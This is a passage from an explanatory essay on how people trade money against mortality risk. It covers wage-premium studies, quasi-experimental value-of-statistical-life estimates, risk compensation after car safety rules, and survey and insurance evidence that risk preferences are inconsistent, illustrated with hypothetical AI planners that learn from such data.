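Peter Dorman has defended this view ever since, most fully with Leslie Boden in *Risk without reward* (2021), a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Dorman and Boden argue that real labour markets have unemployment, and that some employers pay better than others for the same skills. A worker with few options may therefore end up in a job that is both worse paid and more dangerous than her neighbour's, without having traded safety for higher pay. The standard model rules this out for workers of equal ability, because none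 of them would want to swap jobs.

Dorman and Boden draw some of their best evidence from Viscusi's own work. In a 2020 paper, Viscusi and Marquiss estimated separate coefficients on risk for different groups of workers. In the 2007 data, the coefficient was 0.0029 for workers born in the United States and −0.0046 for immigrants from Mexico. If the second coefficient reflected a preference, Mexican immigrants would give up pay to be in more danger. An earlier study by Viscusi put the coefficient for Black workers at just under 60% of the one for white workers. Dorman and Boden ask why anyone should treat white workers' premium as the value those workers place on their lives, if nobody is willing to interpret the results for the other groups that way.

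This is a strong objection to using one coefficient for everybody, but it does not show that the premium is meaningless for every worker. Wages might reveal the preferences only of workers who have good alternatives. Dorman and Boden believe that some workers are amply paid for danger, some partly and some not at all, but they deny that a regression across the whole workforce can be used to identify which workers are in each group.

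They also object to how the studies measure risk. In one of Viscusi's analyses, about 126,000 workers shared some 500 combinations of industry and occupation, so the analysis assigned the same death rate to around 250 people at a time, however safe their own workplaces were. The rates count only fatal injuries, and Dorman and Boden estimate that work-related diseases kill between 5 and 13 times as many people. If diseases kill ten times as many and occur in the same jobs as injuries, the same extra pay covers roughly ten times the risk, and the true VSL is about a tenth of the estimate. If they occur mainly in jobs with few injuries, the jobs with the lowest recorded death rates may be the most dangerous.

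Viscusi and his colleagues have replied with better designs. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2010) followed about 2,000 people as they changed jobs. They compared each worker with himself, which removes the effect of anything constant about him, such as talent, and still found a premium. In one analysis, the percentage premium was almost 50% larger for the best-paid quarter of workers than for the worst-paid quarter. They attributed this to people wanting more safety as they get richer, just as they want bigger houses. Dorman and Boden think instead that better-paid workers have more power to demand compensation. They point out that union members received a larger premium than other workers in nine of ten American studies that Viscusi and Aldy reviewed in 2003.

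Both explanations fit a premium that grows with pay, and the regression forecasts wages equally well whichever is right. But Viscusi's explanation implies that low-paid workers would rather have the money than the safety, while Dorman's implies that they want more of both and cannot get either.

The argument resumed in January 2026, when the statistician Andrew Gelman sided with Dorman in a blog post, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*. One commenter agreed that the regressions of the 1990s could not settle the matter, but said that newer, better-designed studies do find a wage premium for risk. Dorman was largely unconvinced, and objected that a study of fishing crews in Alaska had not separated the danger of bad weather from the unpleasantness of working in it. He added that he would not be surprised if those crews earned a premium, because the risks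 are obvious and capable workers are probably scarce. This concession brings the two sides closer than the post's title suggests, because the standard model describes informed workers whom employers compete to hire.

### Speed limits, soldiers and an airport crossing

Some economists have looked for situations in which the danger or its price changed for reasons unrelated to the people choosing. Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone used changes in American speed limits. A higher limit saves drivers time but causes more deaths. If it saves 100,000 hours for each extra death and an hour is worth $12, a state that raises its limit has accepted $1.2 million in time for each death, so its VSL can be no higher than that. León and Miguel (2016) report in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life* that Ashenfelter and Greenstone's estimates were between $1.0 million and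 $1.5 million.

This method avoids the problem of unmeasured differences between jobs, but it assumes that a state has a preference and that its speed limit reveals it. Gelman finds it hard to take seriously the idea that a policy negotiated in a legislature directly reflects what the public wants. He also recalls that the national limit of 55 miles an hour began in the 1970s to save fuel during the oil embargo. If legislators were thinking about petrol or annoyed motorists, their votes are weak evidence of how anyone weighed travel time against the risk of death.

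*The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) uses the re-enlistment decisions of about 430,000 US Army soldiers between 2002 and 2010. Bonuses for staying and the risk of being killed both varied a great deal over this period, so the researchers could compare how strongly soldiers responded to each. For example, if an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of death put off as many soldiers as another $700 attracted, the value of a statistical life (VSL) would be $700,000. Their average estimates were between $500,000 and $900,000, roughly a tenth of the usual figures for American civilians.

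Soldiers have volunteered for a dangerous job, and some may stay out of loyalty or duty that the bonus does not reflect, so the low figure may be a poor guide to the VSLs of other Americans. Within the Army, soldiers in combat roles had lower VSLs than the rest. But for any one type of soldier, the VSL rose with the level of danger, as the expected-utility model predicts. An analyst who compared combat troops with clerks and ignored the differences between them could easily conclude that danger makes people care less about dying.

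León and Miguel surveyed 561 travellers in Sierra Leone about their present and past crossings of the estuary between the capital, Freetown, and the international airport. Almost everyone who flies has to cross it, so the sample does not consist of people who sought out a risk. The ways to cross differed widely, and news coverage had made the accidents well known.

| Crossing | Fare | Time | Micromorts per trip |
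|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | $2 | 100 minutes, including a bus | 44 |
| Water taxi | $40 | 45 minutes | 26 |
| Hovercraft | $35 to $60 | 40 minutes | 39 |
| Helicopter | The highest | 12 minutes | 184 |

A traveller who takes the water taxi instead of the ferry pays $38 more, avoids about 19 micromorts and saves 55 minutes. If her time were worth nothing, she would be paying about $2 per micromort, which implies a VSL of at least $2 million. If her time is worth $20 an hour, the time saved accounts for $18 of the extra fare, and the implied VSL is at least about $1 million. At $30 an hour, the minimum falls to about $560,000. The estimated value of safety therefore depends heavily on the estimated value of time. León and Miguel dealt with this by fitting a model to choices among all the available crossings. The helicopter helps separate the two values because its passengers pay the most and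 accept seven times the water taxi's risk to save about half an hour.

The average estimated VSL was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others, who came mostly from rich countries. Differences in earnings and in fatalism, the belief that fate decides when one dies, accounted for part of the gap. Travellers seemed to know fairly well which crossings were riskier. But the helicopter's death rate is based on only two crashes, and the water taxi's on a single accident. One more sinking could have roughly doubled the water taxi's rate and changed the estimated VSL, even if travellers' preferences had stayed the same.

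These travellers were also middle-class or wealthy. León and Miguel contrast them with poor households in rural Kenya, where another team measured how much further people would walk to fetch cleaner water. The extra walking implied that they would give up less than $1,000 to prevent a child's death from diarrhoea. It is hard to believe that parents valued a child's life so little. León and Miguel list other reasons why poor households invest so little in preventing disease, including a lack of cash and not knowing what a new product can do.

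### The range a learner would face

An AI system trained only on wage studies would find pooled estimates ranging from $1.3 million, in the corrected analysis by Doucouliagos and colleagues, to more than $12 million, in Viscusi's. Adding the Army's records to its training data would lower the bottom of the range to $500,000. According to Newbold and colleagues, the economist Spencer Banzhaf combined several earlier syntheses and obtained a mean of $7.6 million, with a 90% interval from $2.0 million to $13.1 million.

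The choice of figure would often change what the system does. The road-planning agent from the first section has to weigh 50 hours of delay against 100 micromorts for a worker. If an hour of a driver's time is worth $20, the delay costs $1,000, and the agent should close the lane only if the VSL is above $10 million. It would close the lane at the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million and leave it open at Newbold and colleagues' $8 million. At the soldiers' figure, avoiding the risk to the worker would be worth less than $100.

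Some of this variation is real. Soldiers may well differ from office workers in their tolerance for risk, and people with more money can afford to pay more for safety. A learner could represent such differences by estimating a separate VSL for each group, but its estimate for Mexican immigrants would be negative. The rest comes from analysts who disagree about the same workers. Doucouliagos and colleagues cut the average by three-quarters without observing any new choices, and the premium disappeared when Leigh added a few variables. More payslips of the same kind would make the estimate of γ more precise, but would not show whether miners earn extra because the work is dangerous or because mining pays well for other reasons.

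## Does accepted risk stay fixed when an activity becomes safer?

Most wage studies compare jobs that differ in danger, but the danger of a single activity can also change. When engineers make cars safer or governments introduce safety rules, people may respond by taking less care. Risk compensation is a change in behaviour that offsets some or all of the safety gained from a protective measure.

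The driver at the amber light in the first section must either lose a minute or accept a risk of 0.1 micromort. Suppose he would give up 15 minutes to avoid one micromort. Avoiding the risk at the light is then worth 1.5 minutes to him, so he stops. If a stronger car halves the risk, avoiding it is worth only 0.75 minutes, so he runs the light. His tolerance for risk hasn't changed, but he now takes a small risk at a light where he used to take none.

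### Peltzman and the car safety rules of the 1960s

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in new cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, every occupant had to have a seat belt, and cars also needed padding on the instrument panel, dual brakes, a windshield that was harder to penetrate and a steering column that would absorb energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices.

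The economist Sam Peltzman argued in a 1975 paper that these studies had left out the driver's response. Someone who expects to survive a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may give up some of the extra safety to arrive sooner. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the idea to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber in 1970 and credits Peltzman with developing it more fully.

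Peltzman used trends in published death figures, along with economic and other variables, to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. Comparing this estimate with the actual rate, he found no reduction in total highway deaths. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and there were more non-fatal accidents. In a monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he described the evidence more cautiously, as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

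Peltzman's statistics did not hold up well. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his time-series equations and found them unstable. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to his combining different kinds of death. A boom in motorcycling, for example, would raise deaths outside cars even if car drivers were just as careful. When Robertson accounted for motorcycles, the results favoured the view that regulation had saved lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensating behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

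In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman himself now calls his study "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He adds that his critics accept the theory but disagree about the size of the response.

### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk people are aiming for. *Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of workplace safety, compares this target to the setting on a thermostat. In this theory, drivers who perceive less danger than they are willing to accept drive faster or less carefully until the two match. A better road therefore lowers the accident rate only until drivers notice the improvement,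 and a lasting reduction requires a change in the target.

The entry gives the example of a new cigarette that is half as deadly as the old one. Smokers smoke twice as many, fewer of them quit, and more people start. Deaths from smoking rise, but people cut down on other unhealthy habits, so total lifestyle-related deaths stay about the same.

Peltzman's driver weighs what she gains from speed against what she might lose in a crash, rather than aiming for a set level of risk. A safety device may lead her to drive faster, which could offset some, all or more than all of its benefit. Wilde's drivers also weigh costs and benefits, because the encyclopaedia defines their target as the level of risk at which drivers think their overall utility is greatest. The two theories still disagree about whether a safety device can change the level of risk drivers settle on. Wilde says it cannot unless it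 changes their motives, while in Peltzman's theory the answer depends on how much they gain by going faster.

### A driver choosing a speed

Suppose a driver chooses a speed v. Let b(v) be the benefit she gets from driving at that speed, p(v) the probability that she crashes, and L the harm she suffers if she does, measured in the same units as the benefit. She chooses v to maximise

b(v) − p(v) × L

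Let p(v) = kv², where k depends on the road and the car. Doubling her speed then makes a crash four times as likely. She speeds up until the benefit of going slightly faster equals the extra expected harm, which happens when

b′(v) = 2kvL

Suppose first that b(v) = B ln v, where B measures how much she cares about speed. Going from 30 to 60 km/h is then worth as much to her as going from 60 to 120. Since b′(v) is B/v, multiplying both sides of the condition by v/2 gives

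kv²L = B/2

The left side is her expected harm, pL. The right side does not contain L, so her expected harm is B/2 however severe a crash would be. If an airbag halves L, she compensates completely by driving about 41% faster, so she crashes twice as often and her expected harm is unchanged.

Now suppose that b(v) = −B/v. The benefit of speed levels off sooner, and going from 30 to 60 km/h is worth twice as much as going from 60 to 120. The condition becomes B/v² = 2kvL, so v³ = B/(2kL). Halving L raises her speed by a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 26%. Her expected harm falls by about 21%, compared with the 50% that an engineer would predict by assuming her speed stayed the same.

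| After an airbag halves L | Speed | Crash probability | Driver's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | Unchanged | Unchanged | Down 50% |
| b(v) = B ln v | Up 41% | Up 100% | Unchanged |
| b(v) = −B/v | Up 26% | Up 59% | Down 21% |

The weight she puts on harm is the same in all these cases. The airbag doesn't protect pedestrians, so if collisions with them rise in proportion to other crashes, the danger to them rises by 59% or 100%. Peltzman thought he had found this pattern in the American figures.

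A learner that treated the observed crash rate as the driver's risk tolerance would infer that the airbag had made her more reckless. If it used her expected harm instead, it would infer in the −B/v case that she had become more cautious. Both inferences are wrong, because crash rate and expected harm depend on the car as well as on her preferences. The learner needs to estimate what she gains from speed and how much weight she puts on harm, then recalculate the crash rate for each car. Records of the same driver with and without the airbag would help.

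The driver with the logarithmic benefit behaves exactly as Wilde predicts, yet she is not aiming at any level of risk. Her expected harm stays at B/2 because of the shape of her benefit curve. Complete compensation therefore does not prove that drivers have a target level of risk. The success of safety bonuses, which the ILO Encyclopaedia offers in support of Wilde's approach to prevention, does not prove it either. A bonus that a driver would lose by crashing adds to L, her loss from a crash. If the bonus is worth as much to her as avoiding the injury, L doubles, and in the logarithmic case she crashes half as often. Incomplete compensation is more informative, because Wilde's theory can explain it only if drivers have misjudged the danger or have not yet noticed the change.

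Greater safety can also attract new people to an activity. Johnston, in *Paradoxes of the Safe Society* (2003), uses this to explain why Americans were taking up rock climbing and eating larger meals while worrying more about pollution and disease. Better medicine had made climbing and large meals less deadly, so people who enjoyed them had reason to do more of both. It had also lengthened people's lives, so they had more to lose from risks that brought them no pleasure. If Johnston is right, a learner could find that people had become bolder in sport and more timid about pollution even though their basic preferences had not changed.

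### Seat belts

Leonard Evans gives a simple way to compare the results of different studies in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from his book on traffic safety:

actual improvement = (1 + f) × expected improvement

The expected improvement is what engineers would predict if nobody changed their behaviour, and f measures how people respond. It is 0 if they do not respond and −1 if their response cancels the whole improvement. If f is below −1, the safety measure makes things worse. For the driver with b(v) = −B/v, f is about −0.59.

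Seat belts are useful for testing risk compensation because they protect people inside a car and nobody outside it. If drivers take less care when they wear belts, we would expect more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists to die. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) looked for such an increase in all 50 American states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. Every state except New Hampshire adopted a general belt law during those years.

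Comparing belt use and deaths directly is misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. When Cohen and Einav ignored this, higher belt use was associated with more deaths among people outside cars, which earlier researchers had interpreted as compensation. Cohen and Einav then compared each state with itself over time, using only the changes in belt use that seat-belt laws had produced. This method assumes that the timing of the laws was unrelated to trends in road deaths. They argue that the timing depended mainly on politics and crowded legislative agendas.

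Seat belt laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points where police could fine only drivers they had stopped for another offence, and by about 22 points where they could stop someone just for not wearing a belt. Each 1% increase in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 0.13% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

That result still leaves room for some compensation. Cohen and Einav's standard error implies that a 10% increase in belt use could have changed deaths outside cars by anything from a fall of about 2.8% to a rise of about 2.0%. Roughly 35,000 people a year died inside cars and 5,000 outside, so even a 2.0% rise would have meant about 100 more deaths outside, compared with a central estimate of about 470 fewer inside. Something close to Peltzman's complete offset therefore looks very unlikely for belts.

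However, in one analysis that related deaths directly to the laws and used the logarithm of the death rate, the stricter kind of enforcement was associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. The effect disappeared in the linear version, and they could not explain it.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original results and extended the data to 2019. Laws with stricter enforcement reduced deaths inside cars by 5–9%, and the main analysis again found no effect on people outside. But when they gave larger states more weight, three of four versions of the analysis showed deaths outside cars rising after states moved to stricter enforcement, so a modest increase in risky driving is still possible.

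Studies of individual drivers also disagree. Evans cites a test-track study in which drivers did not systematically change speed when they started or stopped wearing a belt. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a later experiment with an instrumented car found that habitual non-wearers drove faster and closer to the car ahead when the researcher made them buckle up. Evans put f for seat belts between −0.1 and 0.2, before that experiment and both large state-level studies. The main results of the state-level studies fit an f near zero, though the plausible range may be wider than his.

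### Brakes, acceleration and reflector posts

Compensation is much clearer for anti-lock brakes, which help drivers keep control by stopping the wheels from locking. One forecast was that fitting them to every German car would reduce severe crashes by 10–15%. Evans describes a test by Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm, who randomly assigned Munich taxis with and without the brakes to drivers. Random assignment matters because riskier drivers may be more likely to buy such brakes. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no net change. Their drivers seemed to take less care on snow and ice. The additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans thinks the brakes still reduced harm, but by less than expected.

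Evans and Herman measured compensation more directly in 1976. They asked drivers on private roads to judge the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming car, and switched the drivers' car between normal and restricted acceleration. Normal acceleration gave the drivers an extra half-second of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it, or 74%, by accepting shorter gaps.

In Finland, a 1992 study described by the ILO Encyclopaedia added reflector posts to 548 km of randomly selected road and left another 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and there was no sign of fewer accidents per kilometre.

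The speed model does not explain why people would respond more to better brakes or posts than to seat belts. Brakes and posts mainly lower k and belts lower L, but the driver's expected harm is kv²L, so halving either should have the same effect on her speed. However, the model assumes that she knows both k and L, and people may respond more to safety that they can perceive and use. A driver can feel better brakes whenever she uses them and can see further along a road with posts, but a belt makes no noticeable difference until she crashes.

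### Driver assistance

Drivers may be tempted to stop paying attention now that cars can brake for them and warn them when they drift out of their lane. Streetsblog's *Study: Drivers More Reckless When Their Cars Have More 'Safe' AV Tech* (2020) reported on an experiment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT in which cameras recorded drivers becoming less engaged as they grew comfortable with automated features.

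The best recent evidence suggests that any such response is too small to cancel the benefits. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, combined registration records for every vehicle in Texas between 2010 and 2018 with police accident reports. Carmakers introduced driver assistance to different versions of the same model in different years, so the researchers could compare very similar cars with and without it. For example, the most expensive Acura MDX had it from 2015, the middle version had it from 2018, and the cheapest did not get it during the study.

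Driver assistance reduced single-vehicle accidents by 14% and multi-vehicle accidents by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. The estimated change in fatal multi-vehicle accidents was close to zero, but the data were consistent with anything from a 22% fall to a 28% rise. The distance people drove did not change significantly.

These figures already include the effects of whatever drivers did in response. They are evidence that drivers did not cancel out the systems' whole benefit for accidents as a whole, but they cannot show whether the systems would have prevented 15% of accidents or 30% if drivers had stayed as alert as before. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), which covers Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, reports larger crash reductions in cars with more of these features, but its figures have the same limitation.

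MITRE likewise found that cars with automatic braking and lane-keeping assistance had fewer injury crashes of the kinds these systems are designed to prevent. It used police-reported crashes. Maheshri and Winston (2026) distrust this source in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* because it leaves out drivers who avoided crashing.

The evidence suggests that drivers partly compensate for safety measures, to a degree that varies widely. Compensation is probably small for seat belts and large for some improvements to brakes and roads. If all drivers kept to a target level of risk, they would eventually offset all of these measures, but four decades of seat belt laws have not produced the additional deaths among people outside cars that this would imply.

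### When an AI system chooses the safety measure

An AI system that acted on what it had learned from drivers' behaviour would change the conditions that produced that behaviour. Suppose it installs a device that halves the harm per crash in a city where every driver has the benefit curve −B/v. If its forecast treats their speed as fixed, it will predict a 50% fall in expected harm, but the actual fall will be 21% because drivers will speed up. A larger error could follow when the system retrains on the new records. Crashes will have risen by 59%, so if it treats the crash rate as the public's risk tolerance, it will raise its estimate of that tolerance by 59%. After a second such device, the estimate will be about two and a half times the original, although nobody's preferences have changed. The system could then use the inflated estimate to justify a dangerous junction elsewhere, including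 for cyclists, whom neither device protects.

Some safety measures may do harm from the start. Evans describes a five-year study of 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the others. Even allowing for their heavier use, the painted crossings were about twice as dangerous. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel secure while drivers took no more care. The city may also have painted the crossings that were already most dangerous, so the paint may not explain the whole difference. An AI system that had observed people only at unpainted crossings, and assumed they would stay as wary at painted ones, could not have predicted such a change.

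Penalties can also shift behaviour in unexpected ways. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) studied Italy's points licence, under which drivers lose points for traffic offences. They argue that drivers save their points for the offences they find most rewarding. Accidents decreased after the scheme began, but drivers became more compliant only with the seat belt rule. They also found significant offsetting effects on deaths outside cars. An AI system that observed more drivers wearing seat belts could easily mistake this for a general increase in caution.

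Maheshri and Winston suggest testing new safety equipment in simulated traffic, using the kind of real driving data that companies collect to train autonomous vehicles. They think this could work well for automatic brakes that are slightly more responsive than existing ones. It would be much harder for something fundamentally new, such as cars that communicate with traffic signals, because people might drive in ways that do not appear in the training data.

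Maheshri and Winston also expect fully autonomous cars to make safety effects easier to measure, because the driver becomes a passenger and can no longer respond by speeding up. But the passenger's behaviour reveals much less about her risk tolerance. She still decides where and when to travel, while the software chooses the speed and following distance. A system that learned from the car's driving records would mostly recover the trade-offs the manufacturer built into it.

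## Do people's choices and survey answers reveal one consistent attitude to risk?

The driver in the speed model puts the same weight on harm whichever car she drives. In the VSL formula, each person likewise trades money against danger at a single rate, for a given wealth and level of risk. A learner can find that rate only if people apply it fairly consistently. A researcher can check this simply with a survey, by changing the size of a risk and leaving everything else the same.

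### Paying for a larger reduction in risk

Suppose a woman who earns $50,000 a year would pay $300 to lower her chance of dying this year by 3 in 10,000, which gives her a VSL of $1 million. Paying would leave her only 0.6% poorer and very slightly safer, so the rate at which she trades money for safety should barely change. She should then pay almost $200 more for a further reduction of 2 in 10,000. When the risk and the payment are both small, her willingness to pay should be nearly proportional to the reduction in risk.

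Survey answers rarely fit this prediction. *Valuing mortality risk in China* (Hammitt, Geng and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1999 review by Hammitt and Graham in which people offered significantly more for larger reductions in risk in 11 of 14 studies, but never close to proportionally more. It also cites a later analysis of about 850 estimates of the value of a statistical life, which implies that doubling the risk reduction raises willingness to pay by between 13% and 68%.

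Their own data come from Chengdu, where they ran the two surveys behind the 25-fold rise in VSL that the OECD reported. In 2016 interviewers described a painless treatment to 1,051 residents and asked whether they would buy it at a stated price. One version lowered the chance of dying in the coming year by 3 in 10,000 and the other by 5 in 10,000. Hammitt and colleagues calculated that the larger reduction should be worth between 1.53 and 1.67 times as much as the smaller one, after allowing for the effect of the payment on people's incomes. They then fitted the relation

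willingness to pay = a × r^β

where r is the reduction in risk, a is a constant, and β measures how strongly people respond to r. Standard theory puts β between 0.83 and 1. The estimate for the whole sample was 0.44, so people valued the larger reduction at only about 25% more than the smaller one.

Dividing willingness to pay by r gives a VSL of a × r^(β − 1). If β is 1, the VSL is the same whatever the size of the risk. If β is 0.44 throughout, a survey about a risk one-tenth the size will give a VSL 3.6 times as high, so the estimate depends on the size of risk the researcher chooses to ask about.

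Hammitt and colleagues identified a more consistent 42% of respondents, who would take both treatments if they were free and gave the same answer to both offers when the price rose in proportion to the reduction in risk. For this group, β was 0.75, which is statistically compatible with the theory, and the VSL was about $580,000, compared with $180,000 for the whole sample. The selection alone does not explain the improvement in β, because they chose the group by comparing each person's two answers but estimated β by comparing different people's first answers.

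The test is still loose, because someone who would pay the same flat sum for either treatment passes it if both prices are low enough. Most of the rise in the VSL also came from dropping the 48% of people who refused at least one treatment even when it was free. Many of them may not have believed in the treatment, in which case their refusal is weak evidence of how they value their lives, but others may not have wanted it. Passing the test also does not guarantee a moderate figure. In *Valuing Mortality Risk in Kuwait*, Alolayan, Evans and Hammitt applied a similar test to Kuwaiti citizens and estimated a VSL of $18 million to $32 million.

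Difficulty with small probabilities probably explains part of the problem. Andersson and Svensson (2007), in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, found less of this bias among Swedish students who scored higher on cognitive ability. In a 2001 experiment by Corso and colleagues, people who saw the risk as coloured dots or on a ladder of familiar dangers responded appropriately to its size, while those without a visual aid did not. But such aids do not always work. Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*, showed 1,299 Poles a grid of 1,000 squares, with black squares for deaths, and quizzed them on it. The participants' willingness to pay for a heart drug still rose less than proportionally with the number of deaths it would prevent.

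### Buying safety and selling it

In 1980 the economist Richard Thaler described two questions about a 1 in 1,000 risk of a quick and painless death. When he asked people what they would pay for a cure after possible exposure to a disease, they typically answered $200. When he asked how much they would have to be paid to volunteer for the same exposure, they typically answered $10,000. These answers imply VSLs of $200,000 and $10 million.

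Standard theory allows only a tiny gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept for a risk this small. Ana, the invented worker with $1 million and a VSL of $10 million, would pay $9,955 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk and would want $10,055 to take one on. Her two amounts differ by about 1%, whereas those given by Thaler's respondents differed by a factor of 50.

One explanation is loss aversion, a tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A volunteer gives up safety she already has, while a patient who buys a cure gains safety she lacked. But Thaler's two questions also differ in other ways. A volunteer would be responsible for her own death if she died, and she may distrust an experimenter who offers her money to take the risk. The gap may therefore partly reflect feelings about responsibility that are unrelated to the size of the risk.

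Because of this gap, the road-planning agent's choice of starting point determines whether it closes the lane. Leaving the lane open exposes a worker to 100 extra micromorts, worth $20 at the first VSL and $1,000 at the second. If drivers' time is worth $15 an hour, the delay from closing the lane costs $750. The agent would leave the lane open if it treated the closure as something the worker has to buy, and close it if it treated the worker's safety as something he already owns.

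Changing only how a choice is described can reverse people's answers. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. The options were the same as the first group's, but 78% took the gamble. An observer would call the first group cautious and the second bold, but couldn't tell from the answers which group, if either, expressed its real attitude.

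Most effects of wording are smaller. Zawadzki and colleagues randomly assigned their Polish respondents to see annual drug prices of 50–300, 100–600 or 200–1,200 zlotys. The average VSL differed by up to about 25% between these groups, and the differences were not always statistically significant. Neither showing people all the prices in advance nor starting with extreme prices made a clear difference.

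### Gambles that no utility function fits

Surveys about death ask people to imagine something unfamiliar, so inconsistent answers may be poor evidence about ordinary choices. Simple gambles for money avoid this problem because the odds and prizes are plain. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of gambles on which many people's choices contradict expected-utility theory. Kahneman and Tversky gave a simpler version to 95 people in Israel in the 1970s. The prizes were hypothetical, and 3,000 Israeli pounds was about a family's monthly income.

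| | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| | An 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| Second choice | A 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |
| | A 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

Let u be a person's utility function, with u(0) set to zero. Someone who takes the certain 3,000 in the first choice reveals that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

If she then takes the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second, she reveals that

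0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000)

Multiplying the second line by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first. No function u can satisfy both lines, however cautious she is and however quickly extra money loses its value to her. At least 45% of the group must have made both choices, since 80% and 65% add up to 145%.

Her attitude could still be consistent if she weighs outcomes by a distorted version of their probabilities, as Kahneman and Tversky proposed people do. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount, but treats an 80% chance as if it were 60%, a 25% chance as 29% and a 20% chance as 26%. The gamble in the first choice is then worth 2,400 to her, less than the certain 3,000. In the second choice, the chance of 4,000 is worth 1,040 and the chance of 3,000 only 870. A learner with this behavioural model could fit both choices, while one that assumed expected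 utility would have to treat one of them as an error. The choice of model also matters for safety, because someone who gives certainty extra weight may pay more to eliminate a risk of 1 in 10,000 than to halve a risk of 2 in 10,000.

Preference reversals are harder to reconcile with one consistent attitude to risk. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported them in 1971. Tversky and Thaler described a later test with two bets, one offering an 8 in 9 chance of $4 and the other a 1 in 9 chance of $40. In that test, 71% of people chose the safer bet, yet 67% put a higher price on the riskier one. If someone's price for a bet is exactly what it is worth to her, she should choose the bet she prices higher. Assuming a different utility function or different probability weights does not explain the reversal, because either change would affect her choice and her prices together.

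A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and do not adjust enough for the odds. When they choose, they focus more on the chance of winning. Surveys of mortality risk use both formats. Interviewers in Chengdu asked people to accept or refuse a price, while the Polish survey also asked respondents to name one. A learner that pools such answers may be combining two different rankings of the same risks.

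### From one insurance policy to another

People have more reason to think carefully about insurance than about choices in a laboratory. A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer covers the rest, so paying for a lower deductible buys protection against risk. Suppose a household can reduce the deductible on its car policy, its home policy or both from $500 to $250, for $30 a year per policy. It expects a car claim once in ten years and a home claim once in twenty, so the lower deductible would save an average of $25 a year on the car and $12.50 on the home. If the household buys the protection for the home but not for the car, no single degree of caution explains both decisions.

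In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) used households' real choices of car and home insurance deductibles to test whether their risk preferences were the same in both settings. They rejected that hypothesis, and many households seemed more risk-averse about their homes. But the test relied on the assumption that households maximise expected utility and judge their chances of a claim correctly. A household that overestimates the danger of a burglary would look inconsistent even if its attitude to risk were the same for both.

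Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) used a weaker test in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, checking only whether people who took more risk than their colleagues in one setting also did so in others. Their data covered 12,752 American employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who in 2004 had to choose health, drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decide how much of their retirement contributions to put into safe funds. Alcoa had just introduced new options for several kinds of insurance, so few of those insurance choices were carried over from earlier years. Within each kind, the options differed almost only in financial risk.

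The average correlation between the six rankings was 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was 0.59 between the two kinds of disability insurance, 0.40 between health and drug insurance, and no more than 0.06 between retirement investments and any kind of insurance. Adjusting for employees' predicted and actual claims changed this pattern only slightly. Although these correlations look small, an employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as age, sex, pay and other characteristics did.

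Einav and colleagues also estimated that a single level of risk aversion could explain all six choices for just over 30% of employees, even after allowing the general level of caution to differ between settings. Employees could therefore count as consistent even if everyone were twice as cautious about health as about investments, because their ranking by caution would stay the same. A learner that estimated a price for risk from investment choices and applied it to health would then get the wrong price.

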